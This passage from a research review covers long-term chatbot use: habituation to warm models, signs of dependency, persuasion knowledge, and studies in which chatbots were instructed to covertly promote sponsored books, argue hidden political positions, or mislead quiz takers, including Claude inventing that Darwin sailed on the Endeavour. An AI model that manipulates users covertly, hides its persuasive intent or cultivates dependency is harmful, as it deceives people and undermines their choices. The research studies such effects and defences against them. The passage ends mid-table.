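Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later. Their warmth, topic and memory settings were also randomly assigned, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so any difference between a month of conversations and a single one may partly reflect differences between the volunteers.

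### How the warm models lost their lead

After each conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking models (*λ* above zero) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Falling ratings of the warm models account for only about half of this apparently steep loss of charm. Those ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points over the month on a 100-point scale, which would hardly drive anyone away. Ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, or between 3 and 4 points over the month. People may have grown to like the brisk, formal chatbot through the mere exposure effect, or because they found that it did the job.

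Kirk and colleagues call the decline hedonic habituation. The term fits in its everyday sense, but they did not check for the features that distinguish habituation from other declines, such as recovery after a rest. The trial's weekends might have provided a test, since ratings should rebound a little on Mondays if two days' rest restores some of the pleasure. The published analysis would hide any such rebound because it fits a straight line through all the sessions.

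The models' usefulness held up better than their charm. People rated warm and cold models as equally helpful, and this did not change significantly over the month. That fits Gershman's model, in which people keep responding to whatever turns out to matter. Emotional conversations, like warm models, had an early lead that shrank. People first rated them 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than political ones. Their helpfulness ratings also fell, and over the whole month people found them less helpful than political conversations.

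Although the menus let people talk about something different every day, the warm models still lost some of their appeal. Habituation may have generalised, with users tiring of the warm manner whatever the subject. But nobody in the trial had to stick to one subject, so we don't know how much faster the appeal would have faded without the variety.

A warmth setting of 0.5 was the most engaging, while the warmest models put people off. Developers commonly train models on users' reactions to short, isolated conversations, but Kirk and colleagues conclude that these first reactions overstate how much people will enjoy a warm model a few weeks later.

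### Sadness at parting

Every Friday, people also rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and used it as their main measure of wanting. It was 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and faster with warmer models. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood by the model, especially if it was warm.

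Warmth clearly made people sadder to stop, but the rise in sadness over time is harder to interpret. Most of it came in the final week. People were saying goodbye for the weekend on the first three Fridays, but on the last they were losing daily access to the model for good, so their answers to the same question were about a bigger loss. Sadness is also an indirect measure of wanting. If the daily chat had become normal, as in a shift of adaptation level, people would miss it without craving it.

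The researchers therefore added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study they told people that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their model or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so people who stayed to say goodbye were not paid for the extra time. About 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6 points, compared with 35.9 for those who left.

The goodbyes may partly reflect good manners, since many people say please and thank you to machines. Moderately warm models received the most goodbyes, but the coldest models also received many, so on average warm and cold models did not differ significantly. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

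The odds of a participant saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which politeness alone would not explain. The rate was 44% in the long trial, which implies roughly 28% in the short one. But participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Evidence on future plans is firmer, because it comes from comparisons within each trial. People who had talked to a warm model for a month rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than people who had talked to a cold one. Emotional conversations raised it by 7.5 points compared with political ones. In the single-session trial, neither warmth nor topic had a detectable effect a month later, so repeated exposure seems to have created the interest.

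### Wanting more while liking less

Averages cannot show whether the same people came to want the model more and like it less, so Kirk and colleagues fitted separate trends to each person's ratings of wanting and liking. They then sorted people by whether each trend rose or fell.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

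They describe the 23.0% in the top right as showing signals of dependency. That label is strong for what they measured, because they sorted people only by the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell slightly counts the same as someone who had come to dislike the model.

The share is also no higher than chance would produce. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two trends were independent, about 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have shown both. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do.

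The effect of the models on the size of this group is more informative, because people were assigned to models at random. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one, or about 4 percentage points. The difference between emotional and political topics was the same size, with more people showing the pattern on emotional topics. Among people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, one extra person showed the pattern for every 11, or about 9 points, compared with people who had neither. That combination is the closest to what companion apps sell.

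### No gain in wellbeing

Warm models made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health, so there was no measured benefit to offset the worry about growing attachment. The researchers scored both using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing, which participants filled in before and after the month. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects.

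People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, those who discussed their feelings had marginally worse emotional health than those who argued about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed political topics had improved and those who discussed emotional topics had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats do no direct harm but take the place of something more beneficial. This interpretation again depends on the comparison between trials.

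### What memory added

The memory condition comes closest to testing whether a chatbot that knows its user can stay fresh. Another model, GPT-4o, summarised each conversation, recording facts about the user, their preferences and feelings, and any advice the chatbot had given. From the second day, the chatbot received these notes and an instruction to use them.

Users whose model had memory rated it 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 among those whose model had none. Yet memory did not make the model more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it did not slow the decline in the model's appeal. It moved people 3 points towards seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool, whereas warmth moved them by more than 14. Memory also made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious to them.

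This is evidence against the strong claim that personalisation alone is enough to keep users from tiring of a chatbot. About 1,000 people had the version with memory and about 1,000 had the version without it. Together they gave more than 37,000 ratings of each quality, so a large benefit would probably have shown up in the data.

Memory may have had little to add because warmth already made the model feel personalised. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a warm model rated it 13 points higher for personalisation than the others did. A model that keeps mentioning the user's bad back or difficult sister could also become repetitive, though the trial did not examine this.

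The result is much weaker evidence about a system that tries to retain its user. The model's notes made it minimally adaptive, because its replies depended on what the user had said the day before. But it never saw the ratings, so it could not detect that someone was getting bored, and it had no aim of preventing boredom. Its warmth stayed at the same setting all month, even for users who were tiring of it.

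A system built to keep people talking could detect when their replies got shorter, try a cooler tone, a new subject or a few days' silence, and learn which of these worked on each person. The trial tested nothing like this. Llama-3.1-70B was also far smaller than the leading models at the time.

We don't yet know from the trial whether attachment makes people easier to influence, either. Each week participants also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity with the model, and the researchers recorded whether it swayed them. They kept those results for a separate paper.

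### Other weeks and months with chatbots

The pleasure also faded to some extent in studies of other chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily chat with a companion, but the relief tended to shrink over the week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short chats with a bot called Mitsuku over three weeks. Over time they felt less drawn to it and told it less about themselves, and they did not come to see it as a friend. Mitsuku predates the current generation of language models, so its conversation may simply have become repetitive.

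People can also warm to a chatbot that isn't designed to win them over, as they did to Kirk and colleagues' cold models. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 users of AI companions to talk once a week for four weeks to a plain research bot with no designed personality. At first they saw it very differently from their own companions, but in the third week, after only a few short conversations, their perceptions of the two began to converge. These people already had a companion and may have carried their habits over to the new bot.

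The most direct evidence of wanting is what people do when nobody pays them. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion app Replika or play newspaper word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the payments stopped, 62% of the games group said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting.

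That is a much harder test than a goodbye, and the chatbot did badly on it. Word games also offer a fresh puzzle every day, which should help their appeal last, according to the hedonic adaptation prevention model. But the 22% amounts to 14 people, six of whom were still using Replika when the researchers asked. A study of this size is too small to reveal much about a small minority who might become attached, and companion apps may earn most of their money from such people, just as slot machines do in Doctorow's example.

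In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a larger trial, run with ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-topic conversations. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with little change over the four weeks. Most were evidently doing what the study required, so the time they spent is a poor measure of how much they wanted to talk.

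By the end of the trial, people were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The people who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, and loneliness may have led them to talk for longer.

The effects of topic are better supported, but they don't fully match those in Kirk and colleagues' British trial. People given personal topics became slightly less emotionally dependent than people who could talk about anything, whereas in the British trial emotional topics increased reliance. The two teams compared personal conversation with different alternatives and asked different questions about dependence, which may explain the difference.

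*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same 981 people, found a clearer shift in whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the group with personal topics but hardly moved in the group with impersonal topics, so the season is unlikely to explain the rise.

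Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments that suggest a reason. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI, then talked for five minutes to one or the other, assigned at random. Those who preferred a human but got the AI did not find it more empathetic or enjoyable than other participants found their human partners. But they were more likely to choose AI next time than those who preferred a human and got one.

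This has a simpler explanation than wanting without liking. After the chat, participants rated the AI as much more supportive than they had expected, so they had learned something about it. The same could be true of the people in the British trial who became more interested in AI companionship. A user who has learned that a chatbot is a decent listener can return to it without craving it, and habituation would not erase that knowledge.

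Researchers have also followed users for longer, though without randomly assigning who used a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. The people who had used the app most intensively at the start were the most likely to still be using it heavily. Continued heavy use went with lower wellbeing, mainly because these users spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues measured that time only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether using the chatbot reduced it or people turned to the chatbot because they already spent little time with others.

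Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt less connected to others went on to use social chatbots more, and people who used them more went on to feel lonelier on one measure but not on a broader one.

Users' public posts give a similar picture. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study that compared Replika users' Reddit posts over time with those of similar people. The Replika users wrote more and more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers used statistical techniques to isolate the companion's effect. Even so, the 18 companion users they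 interviewed often said they had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or a break-up, so some of the distress may have come first.

The surveys and the trials also study different people. Trials mostly recruit volunteers who were not looking for a companion, and many of them lose interest as soon as the payments end. Half of the users Zhang and colleagues recruited had been on Character.AI for more than a year, so anyone who tired of it quickly had left before the first questionnaire. Fading pleasure may well protect the typical trial volunteer, but it evidently had not been enough to make these long-standing users leave.

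## How people learn to recognise persuasion

Someone who has talked to a chatbot daily for a year may still enjoy it and read every word, but stop taking its advice after realising that it is promoting a product. This protection comes from persuasion knowledge rather than boredom.

### Seeing a compliment as a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders and how they cope with them. In their model, people draw on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject of the message, such as how savings accounts work. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, such as whether a bank pays its staff commission. Persuasion knowledge is about persuasion in general, including which tactics exist, how well they work and whether they are fair. According to the online notes *Persuasion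 and attitude change*, people use the same knowledge to persuade others.

Friestad and Wright describe a change of meaning that happens when a person first sees something as a tactic. A customer trying on a jacket may take a shop assistant's compliment as friendliness until they hear the assistant say the same thing to the next customer. They then see the compliment as a sales technique and may reinterpret earlier remarks too. This need not lead to resistance, since the customer may still want the jacket.

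Unlike habituation, which takes repetition, a change of meaning can happen during a single compliment. The customer can then recognise flattery in other shops, from other assistants and in different words. Repetition can still help people notice a tactic, as it did for the newspaper readers who grew suspicious of a repeated sentence about microcredit. If people respond less over several messages, either process may therefore be the cause. To persuade people again after they have recognised a tactic, an adaptive system would have to find a tactic they don't know or hide its purpose.

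*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge makes people cope more actively with persuasion attempts and judge marketers' actions less favourably. The results vary considerably, possibly because people often have this knowledge but don't use it.

### Too busy to notice

Working out someone's motive takes attention. In 2000 Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani studied this with scenes in which a shop assistant flatters a customer. Participants either took the customer's role or observed. When the compliment came before the sale, the motive was obvious, and both groups recognised the flattery as a sales tactic. When the motive was less obvious, those in the customer's role judged the assistant more sincere than the observers did, because the conversation left them less attention for working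 out why the assistant was being nice.

*Vigilant Against Manipulation* reports that people who focus on avoiding losses were more vigilant than people who focus on making gains, except when the manipulative intent was glaring or when nothing pointed to it. Prompting people who focus on gains to be suspicious made them react like those who focus on avoiding losses.

A chatbot user is in the customer's position, reading long answers and thinking up replies, with no one else observing. If Campbell and Kirmani's result carries over to chatbots, users will often miss a motive they would spot in a transcript of someone else's conversation.

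### Labels on sponsored content

Companies pay for their brands to appear in films, blogs and videos, where they don't look like advertising, and regulators have responded by requiring labels. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers covering 57 distinct data sets and 278,791 respondents. It reports the effect of a label on each outcome as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

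| Outcome | Average correlation with a label |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.11 |
| Credibility | −0.13 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise act | −0.02 (not significant) |

Based on squared correlations, labels account for nearly 7% of the variation in understanding but only about 1% of the variation in attitudes to the brand.

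Eisend and colleagues also modelled how the outcomes are connected. People who recognised content as advertising remembered the brand better and did not think less of it. Understanding that somebody was trying to persuade them lowered people's opinion of the brand but did not affect their memory of it. The causal order in such a model is partly assumed, but the results suggest that a label which only identifies an advertisement may do the advertiser little harm.

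Labels that mentioned the intention to persuade raised understanding more (0.45) than other labels did (0.20), although the higher figure is based on only six estimates. Labels shown after the content worsened attitudes more (−0.35) than earlier labels did (−0.05), perhaps because people had to reinterpret what they had already enjoyed as entertainment. Adults became better at recognising advertising (0.30), but children and adolescents hardly improved (0.02).

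Sponsorship labels did less damage to brands in later studies than in earlier ones. People seem to have come to mind sponsorship less. Habituation to the labels is another possible explanation, but if people had stopped noticing the labels, they should also have become worse at recognising sponsorship, and they did not.

### Practising resistance in advance

Psychologists have tried to give people this kind of defence before they need it. William McGuire devised the best-known method, inoculation, in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains the analogy with a vaccine: a weakened argument against a belief prompts people to prepare defences against a stronger one.

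McGuire worked with beliefs that students had probably never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. He gave them a few arguments against a belief, along with refutations, and later exposed them to a full attack on it. The first stage showed students that someone could challenge the belief and how to answer. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Banas and Rains found that this treatment also protects people against counterarguments it didn't include, an effect researchers call umbrella protection.

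*When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes this defence of particular beliefs from newer lessons that teach people to recognise manipulative techniques. In one field experiment, researchers used YouTube's advertising slots to show 90-second lessons to about 5.4 million users. The videos gave weakened examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. *When Truth Misleads* warns that such lessons may fail or backfire with people who distrust whoever gives them.

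*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) notes that protection can weaken as people forget the lesson and encounter propaganda again. In five experiments that Maertens and colleagues published in 2025, text and video lessons could still work after a month, while games lost their effect faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson restored some of the protection.

Forgetting makes it harder to use a month's break to tell habituation from persuasion knowledge. The message may become more persuasive again after the break because the habituated response has recovered, or because people have forgotten what they learned about the tactic. A short reminder of the lesson could distinguish these explanations, since it should restore resistance only if people had forgotten.

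Many people see no need for such lessons because they think persuasion works only on others. Brad Sagarin and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish advertisements that cited real experts from those that used impostors, such as an actor dressed as an expert. The students applied the lesson to advertisements they had not seen before, and still did so later, outside the laboratory. The training worked best when the experimenters let students judge a misleading advertisement and then showed them that it had fooled them, rather than just telling them they were vulnerable.

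### What a conversation with a chatbot hides

People recognise advertisements partly by their position on a page, their design and the name of a sponsor. A chatbot can recommend a product in the same voice and format as its other answers, without naming a sponsor. It can also use facts to persuade, which few people would see as a sales trick even if someone had selected the facts to favour one side.

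In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so readers choosing blindly would have picked one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, readers said whether the system had seemed biased and which books it had favoured. Each reader's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

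| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers choosing one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search engine to a chatbot alone made no significant difference. The large increase came when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. Only 22% of readers in that group noticed any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the time when they named the favoured books. As with Campbell and Kirmani's customers, the hard part was becoming suspicious at all. The experiment had no human salesperson, so we don't know whether readers would have noticed bias more often if it came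 from a person.

Hiding the intent made the chatbot harder to detect but also much less persuasive. The same trade-off would apply to an adaptive system, since more forceful persuasion gives the user more to notice.

Users may notice signs of persuasion over weeks that they would miss in one session. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Compared with users of an unmodified version, these users rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although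 they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages.

The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. Recognition probably explains little of that gap, because four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the topic, and those who did mostly got brief mentions.

### Telling users what the chatbot wants

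Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, using facts and evidence. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of people in every group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information.

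A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would promote and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. This contrast fits Eisend and colleagues' model, in which recognising an advertisement affected people's opinions less than understanding its purpose did. The third group also reported looking for flaws in the arguments more often and found the chatbot more manipulative.

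Resistance can also come from reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose may push back to reassert it, even against a good argument. Reactance usually involves anger, but the third group was not significantly angrier than the group with only the AI label, and average anger stayed below 2 on a seven-point scale in every group. The disclosure seems to have made people argue back more than it made them angry. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they cannot tell which caused which.

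A much vaguer warning may be enough. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may select information to favour one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in political opinions by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings' effect did not vary significantly across issues, or between chatbots that used facts and those that appealed to emotion. This suggests that people can discount a factual argument once they suspect that the facts were chosen to favour one side.

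The warning and labels in the book experiment had a much smaller effect, lowering the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The drop was not statistically significant and was about a seventh of the amount by which that share exceeded chance. Readers may have seen little harm in taking a promoted book that sounded good, whereas people may be more reluctant to let a chatbot change their politics.

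All of these warnings were new to the people who saw them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as users get used to the disclosure. Users could come to ignore a notice at the start of every chat, as office workers ignore security alerts, and their defence might then weaken before the chatbot's arguments lose their effect. No one has yet tested this over weeks of conversation.

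In the British experiment, the researchers also didn't give the chatbot any information about what its users had read, so that it would behave identically in every group. An adaptive system might detect that a user is arguing back and respond by conceding a point or switching to another line of argument. The experiment therefore shows that disclosure works against a chatbot that isn't designed to overcome it.

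### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a longer lesson, a tutorial of about 15 minutes called LLMimic that puts people in the position of a language model in training. Participants first predict the next word in a text, then imitate model answers to questions, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. The examples include manipulative messages, and at one point participants produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

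The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then used one of three randomly assigned chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, and the third helped to book a hotel in New York while prioritising "featured" hotels.

After the tutorial, people's odds of paying or choosing the target hotel were 42% lower. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. Participants also knew the payments were hypothetical, so refusing one would not have saved them any money.

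It isn't clear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own understanding of AI, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so lower trust cannot explain the difference either. Since the video taught AI history, the benefit may have come from practice with persuasion, which would make LLMimic closer to inoculation than to a computing lesson.

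Persuasion succeeded less often in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal and the hotel booking, but the statistical evidence comes from pooling them. People who had taken the tutorial still rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful (6.17 out of 7, against 5.31) and more socially responsible, and they spent longer with it. Fan and colleagues interpret the better ratings as a sign of discernment, but acknowledge that the lower success rates suggest general resistance.

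The hotel booking is a flawed test of whether training makes people reject good advice. Fan and colleagues class it as ethical persuasion, but they also found that the chatbot relied heavily on biased information and appeals to scarcity, so people who rejected its featured hotel may have been right to do so.

### Suspicion and honest advice

Teaching people about persuasion could make them cynical, so that they reject true claims along with false ones. An early reanalysis of inoculation games found that players became more inclined to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones.

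A larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and measured their ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news separately from their general tendency to believe or disbelieve. Games and videos improved the ability without changing the tendency. The team included Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who helped to develop these interventions, but it used the same kind of analysis as the critics and covered many more studies. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the result a direct rebuttal.

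Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, obtained a more modest result with 749 Americans. They taught some of them 13 groups of persuasion strategies that are common in false claims, and reminded them that a claim can use such a strategy and still be true. Belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale, regardless of what people were taught. The lesson's benefit was small and mostly limited to unfamiliar topics, where the gap between belief in true and false claims grew by 0.42 points. Across all topics, the gap grew by an average of 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant.

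The reminder may matter. When Guo and colleagues gave the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell but its ratings of false claims did not. They did not detect this problem in people.

The students in the experiments by Sagarin and colleagues also became more discerning about advertising. Teaching them a specific way to tell legitimate appeals to authority from illegitimate ones made advertisements with impostors less persuasive to them and those with genuine experts more persuasive, which is a better outcome than general resistance.

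The evidence for chatbots is less complete. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI, which fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100. But people can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument in a particular conversation. Most of the political issues in these experiments had reasonable arguments on both sides, and the researchers did not compare responses to good and bad arguments. Halving the chatbot's influence may therefore have protected people from misleading arguments or made them ignore useful ones.

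## How people learn to distrust a bad adviser

A warning comes before people know how a particular chatbot behaves. Learned distrust develops as they use it, and depends on the adviser's record. If a chatbot sends someone to a restaurant that closed years ago, that person has a reason to doubt its next recommendation, even if they know nothing about persuasion tactics.

In an influential 2010 paper, the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, with five colleagues, argued that people can safely listen to others only because they have ways to avoid being misled, which they called epistemic vigilance. Vigilance towards a source means considering whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. Vigilance towards content means checking a claim against what one already believes. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argued that these checks work well and that people are much less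 gullible than most of us assume.

If people learn from experience to distrust a bad adviser, experiments with a single conversation may exaggerate how persuasive AI is, because participants have no time to find out whether the adviser is any good. Experiments with several conversations can test this and help show whether a falling response comes from habituation or learning.

### A quiz with a partner who might be lying

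For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz. Of these, 888 answered ten two-option questions, and the other 354 acted as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted before each answer with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic.

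For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. The questions covered trivia, short-term forecasts, and pairs of answers, one of them made up. In one chat about whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle, Claude told the quiz taker that the ship was the Endeavour, and that people mix up the two because Darwin wrote about beagles.

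| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader towards the right answer | | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed the persuader towards the wrong answer | | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Overall, people followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude was better than paid humans at both helping and misleading people. The two measures in the table don't add up exactly because the researchers scored the forecasts differently for each.

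On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human. This lead shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success did not change significantly. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the humans from the first study and lost 0.8 points per question.

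When Claude argued for a wrong answer, it lost 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the last. The loss was smaller when it argued for a right answer, at 0.45 points per question, and was not statistically significant.

### Tired of the style, or wise to the lies

If quiz takers had simply begun to ignore Claude, they would have answered as if they were alone. Claude had been raising accuracy by 12 points when it told the truth and lowering it by 15 when it lied, so it would have lost about as much influence in both cases. The uneven loss is therefore hard to explain by habituation alone.

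It doesn't fit blanket distrust either, because people who distrust everything an adviser says ignore its good advice too. More likely, people who had begun to doubt Claude checked its claims more carefully and accepted the true ones. But this reasoning depends on a difference between each model's decline on false answers and its decline on true ones. The team did not test that difference directly. They compared each model's decline with that of the humans.

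Liu and colleagues looked for signs that people had tired of the models' style. Repeated vocabulary was not a clear cause. On average, 44.5% of the words in Claude's messages had already appeared in its earlier messages to the same person, compared with 43.4% for humans, and the humans' figure rose faster during the quiz. Repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices were a more plausible cause. Using a newer Claude model to count them, the team found an average of 5.3 in Claude's conversations and 3.1 in the humans'. The team suggests that people may have recognised these patterns as persuasive tactics, which would be persuasion knowledge rather than habituation.

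That count is weak evidence. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, so Claude's text offered far more chances to find a pattern. The comparison also shows only that the models were more repetitive than people, not that the quiz takers with the most repetitive conversations lost trust fastest.

The evidence for learning is somewhat stronger. The researchers looked at cases where Claude argued for a wrong answer but the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. Afterwards, the rate at which quiz takers followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. For DeepSeek the rate fell from 67.0% to 57.4%, while for human persuaders it barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

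Participants were not randomly assigned to catch Claude lying, so the 12-point drop in its influence after a caught lie could have another cause. People who know more catch more lies and are harder to mislead afterwards, but this difference should have produced a similar drop with human persuaders, and it did not. The questions after a caught lie also came later in the quiz, when Claude was losing influence anyway, but a loss of 1 point per question is too small to explain the drop. All of these analyses were exploratory: the team had not committed to them before seeing the data, so they are better at suggesting an explanation than at confirming one.

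The models' confidence may help explain why people marked them down but not the humans. Claude hedged less than the human persuaders and used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the statistical model, this confident language partly accounted for Claude's advantage. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which confident speakers seemed more credible at first but lost that benefit when their claims proved false.

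General suspicion of AI is a less likely explanation, because about half of the people with a human persuader wrongly believed they were talking to an AI, and those people showed no significant decline in following wrong answers. This comparison had few participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

### Five conversations, with and without the answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided the problem of who catches a lie by setting the adviser's record in advance. In each of four experiments, people answered 30 tricky two-option questions about science, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of these with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

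In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for each answer twice. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the person's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the person gave in.

In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 95% of those with a helpful adviser gave in, compared with 80% for the mixed adviser and 61% for the unhelpful one. In the second experiment, 128 other students never saw the correct answers, and the adviser's record made no difference: 90% gave in to the helpful adviser, 88% to the mixed one and 89% to the unhelpful one.

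The two groups had taken part at different times, so the third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not. To make the test harder, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

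| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
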